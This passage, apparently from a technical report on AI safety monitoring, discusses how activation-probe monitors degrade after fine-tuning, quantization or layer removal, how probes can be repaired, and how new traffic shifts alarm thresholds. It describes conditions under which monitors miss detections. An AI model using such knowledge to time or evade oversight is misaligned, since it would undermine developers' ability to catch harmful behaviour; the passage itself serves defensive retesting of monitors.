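Fine-tuning the model is the clearest reason to test again. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of combinations, depending on the method, and dropped below 0.70 in about 14%. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. After it, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3% of combinations and never dropped below 0.70. Bakker and Louizos found the same contrast when they fine-tuned models to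 refuse harmful requests.

The frequency of large drops also depended on the type of monitor. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

A small fall in AUROC can hide a large loss of detection at a strict threshold. Across all updates, the median AUROC of Duan's probes for harmful requests fell by 0.024, but the share they caught at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. A retest should therefore use the monitor's real threshold.

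Duan could often repair a probe without new labels by running the old and new models on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a follow-up test, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard, but many cases recovered almost completely.

Repairing the probe does not restore the model's earlier self-correction. Duan's probes detected properties of prompts, and a probe can still detect errors perfectly after an update changes how many of them the model corrects. Fine-tuning can change the wrong-dip, and removing or simplifying late layers can turn corrected errors into failures, so that alarms that were once unnecessary become necessary. After either kind of change, the developer should repeat the three-group test. After quantization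 alone, a quick check of the probe and a small sample of corrected cases may be enough.

New traffic can invalidate a threshold even if the model stays the same. In the sepsis study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. Each site had tuned the model to its own patients, which may explain part of that range. A shared threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and raised more false alarms than necessary at the other three sites.

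For a language model, new traffic could mean a new group of users, another language, different tools or a change to the standing instructions. Longer tasks also count as new traffic, because the monitor can raise an alarm on each extra call.
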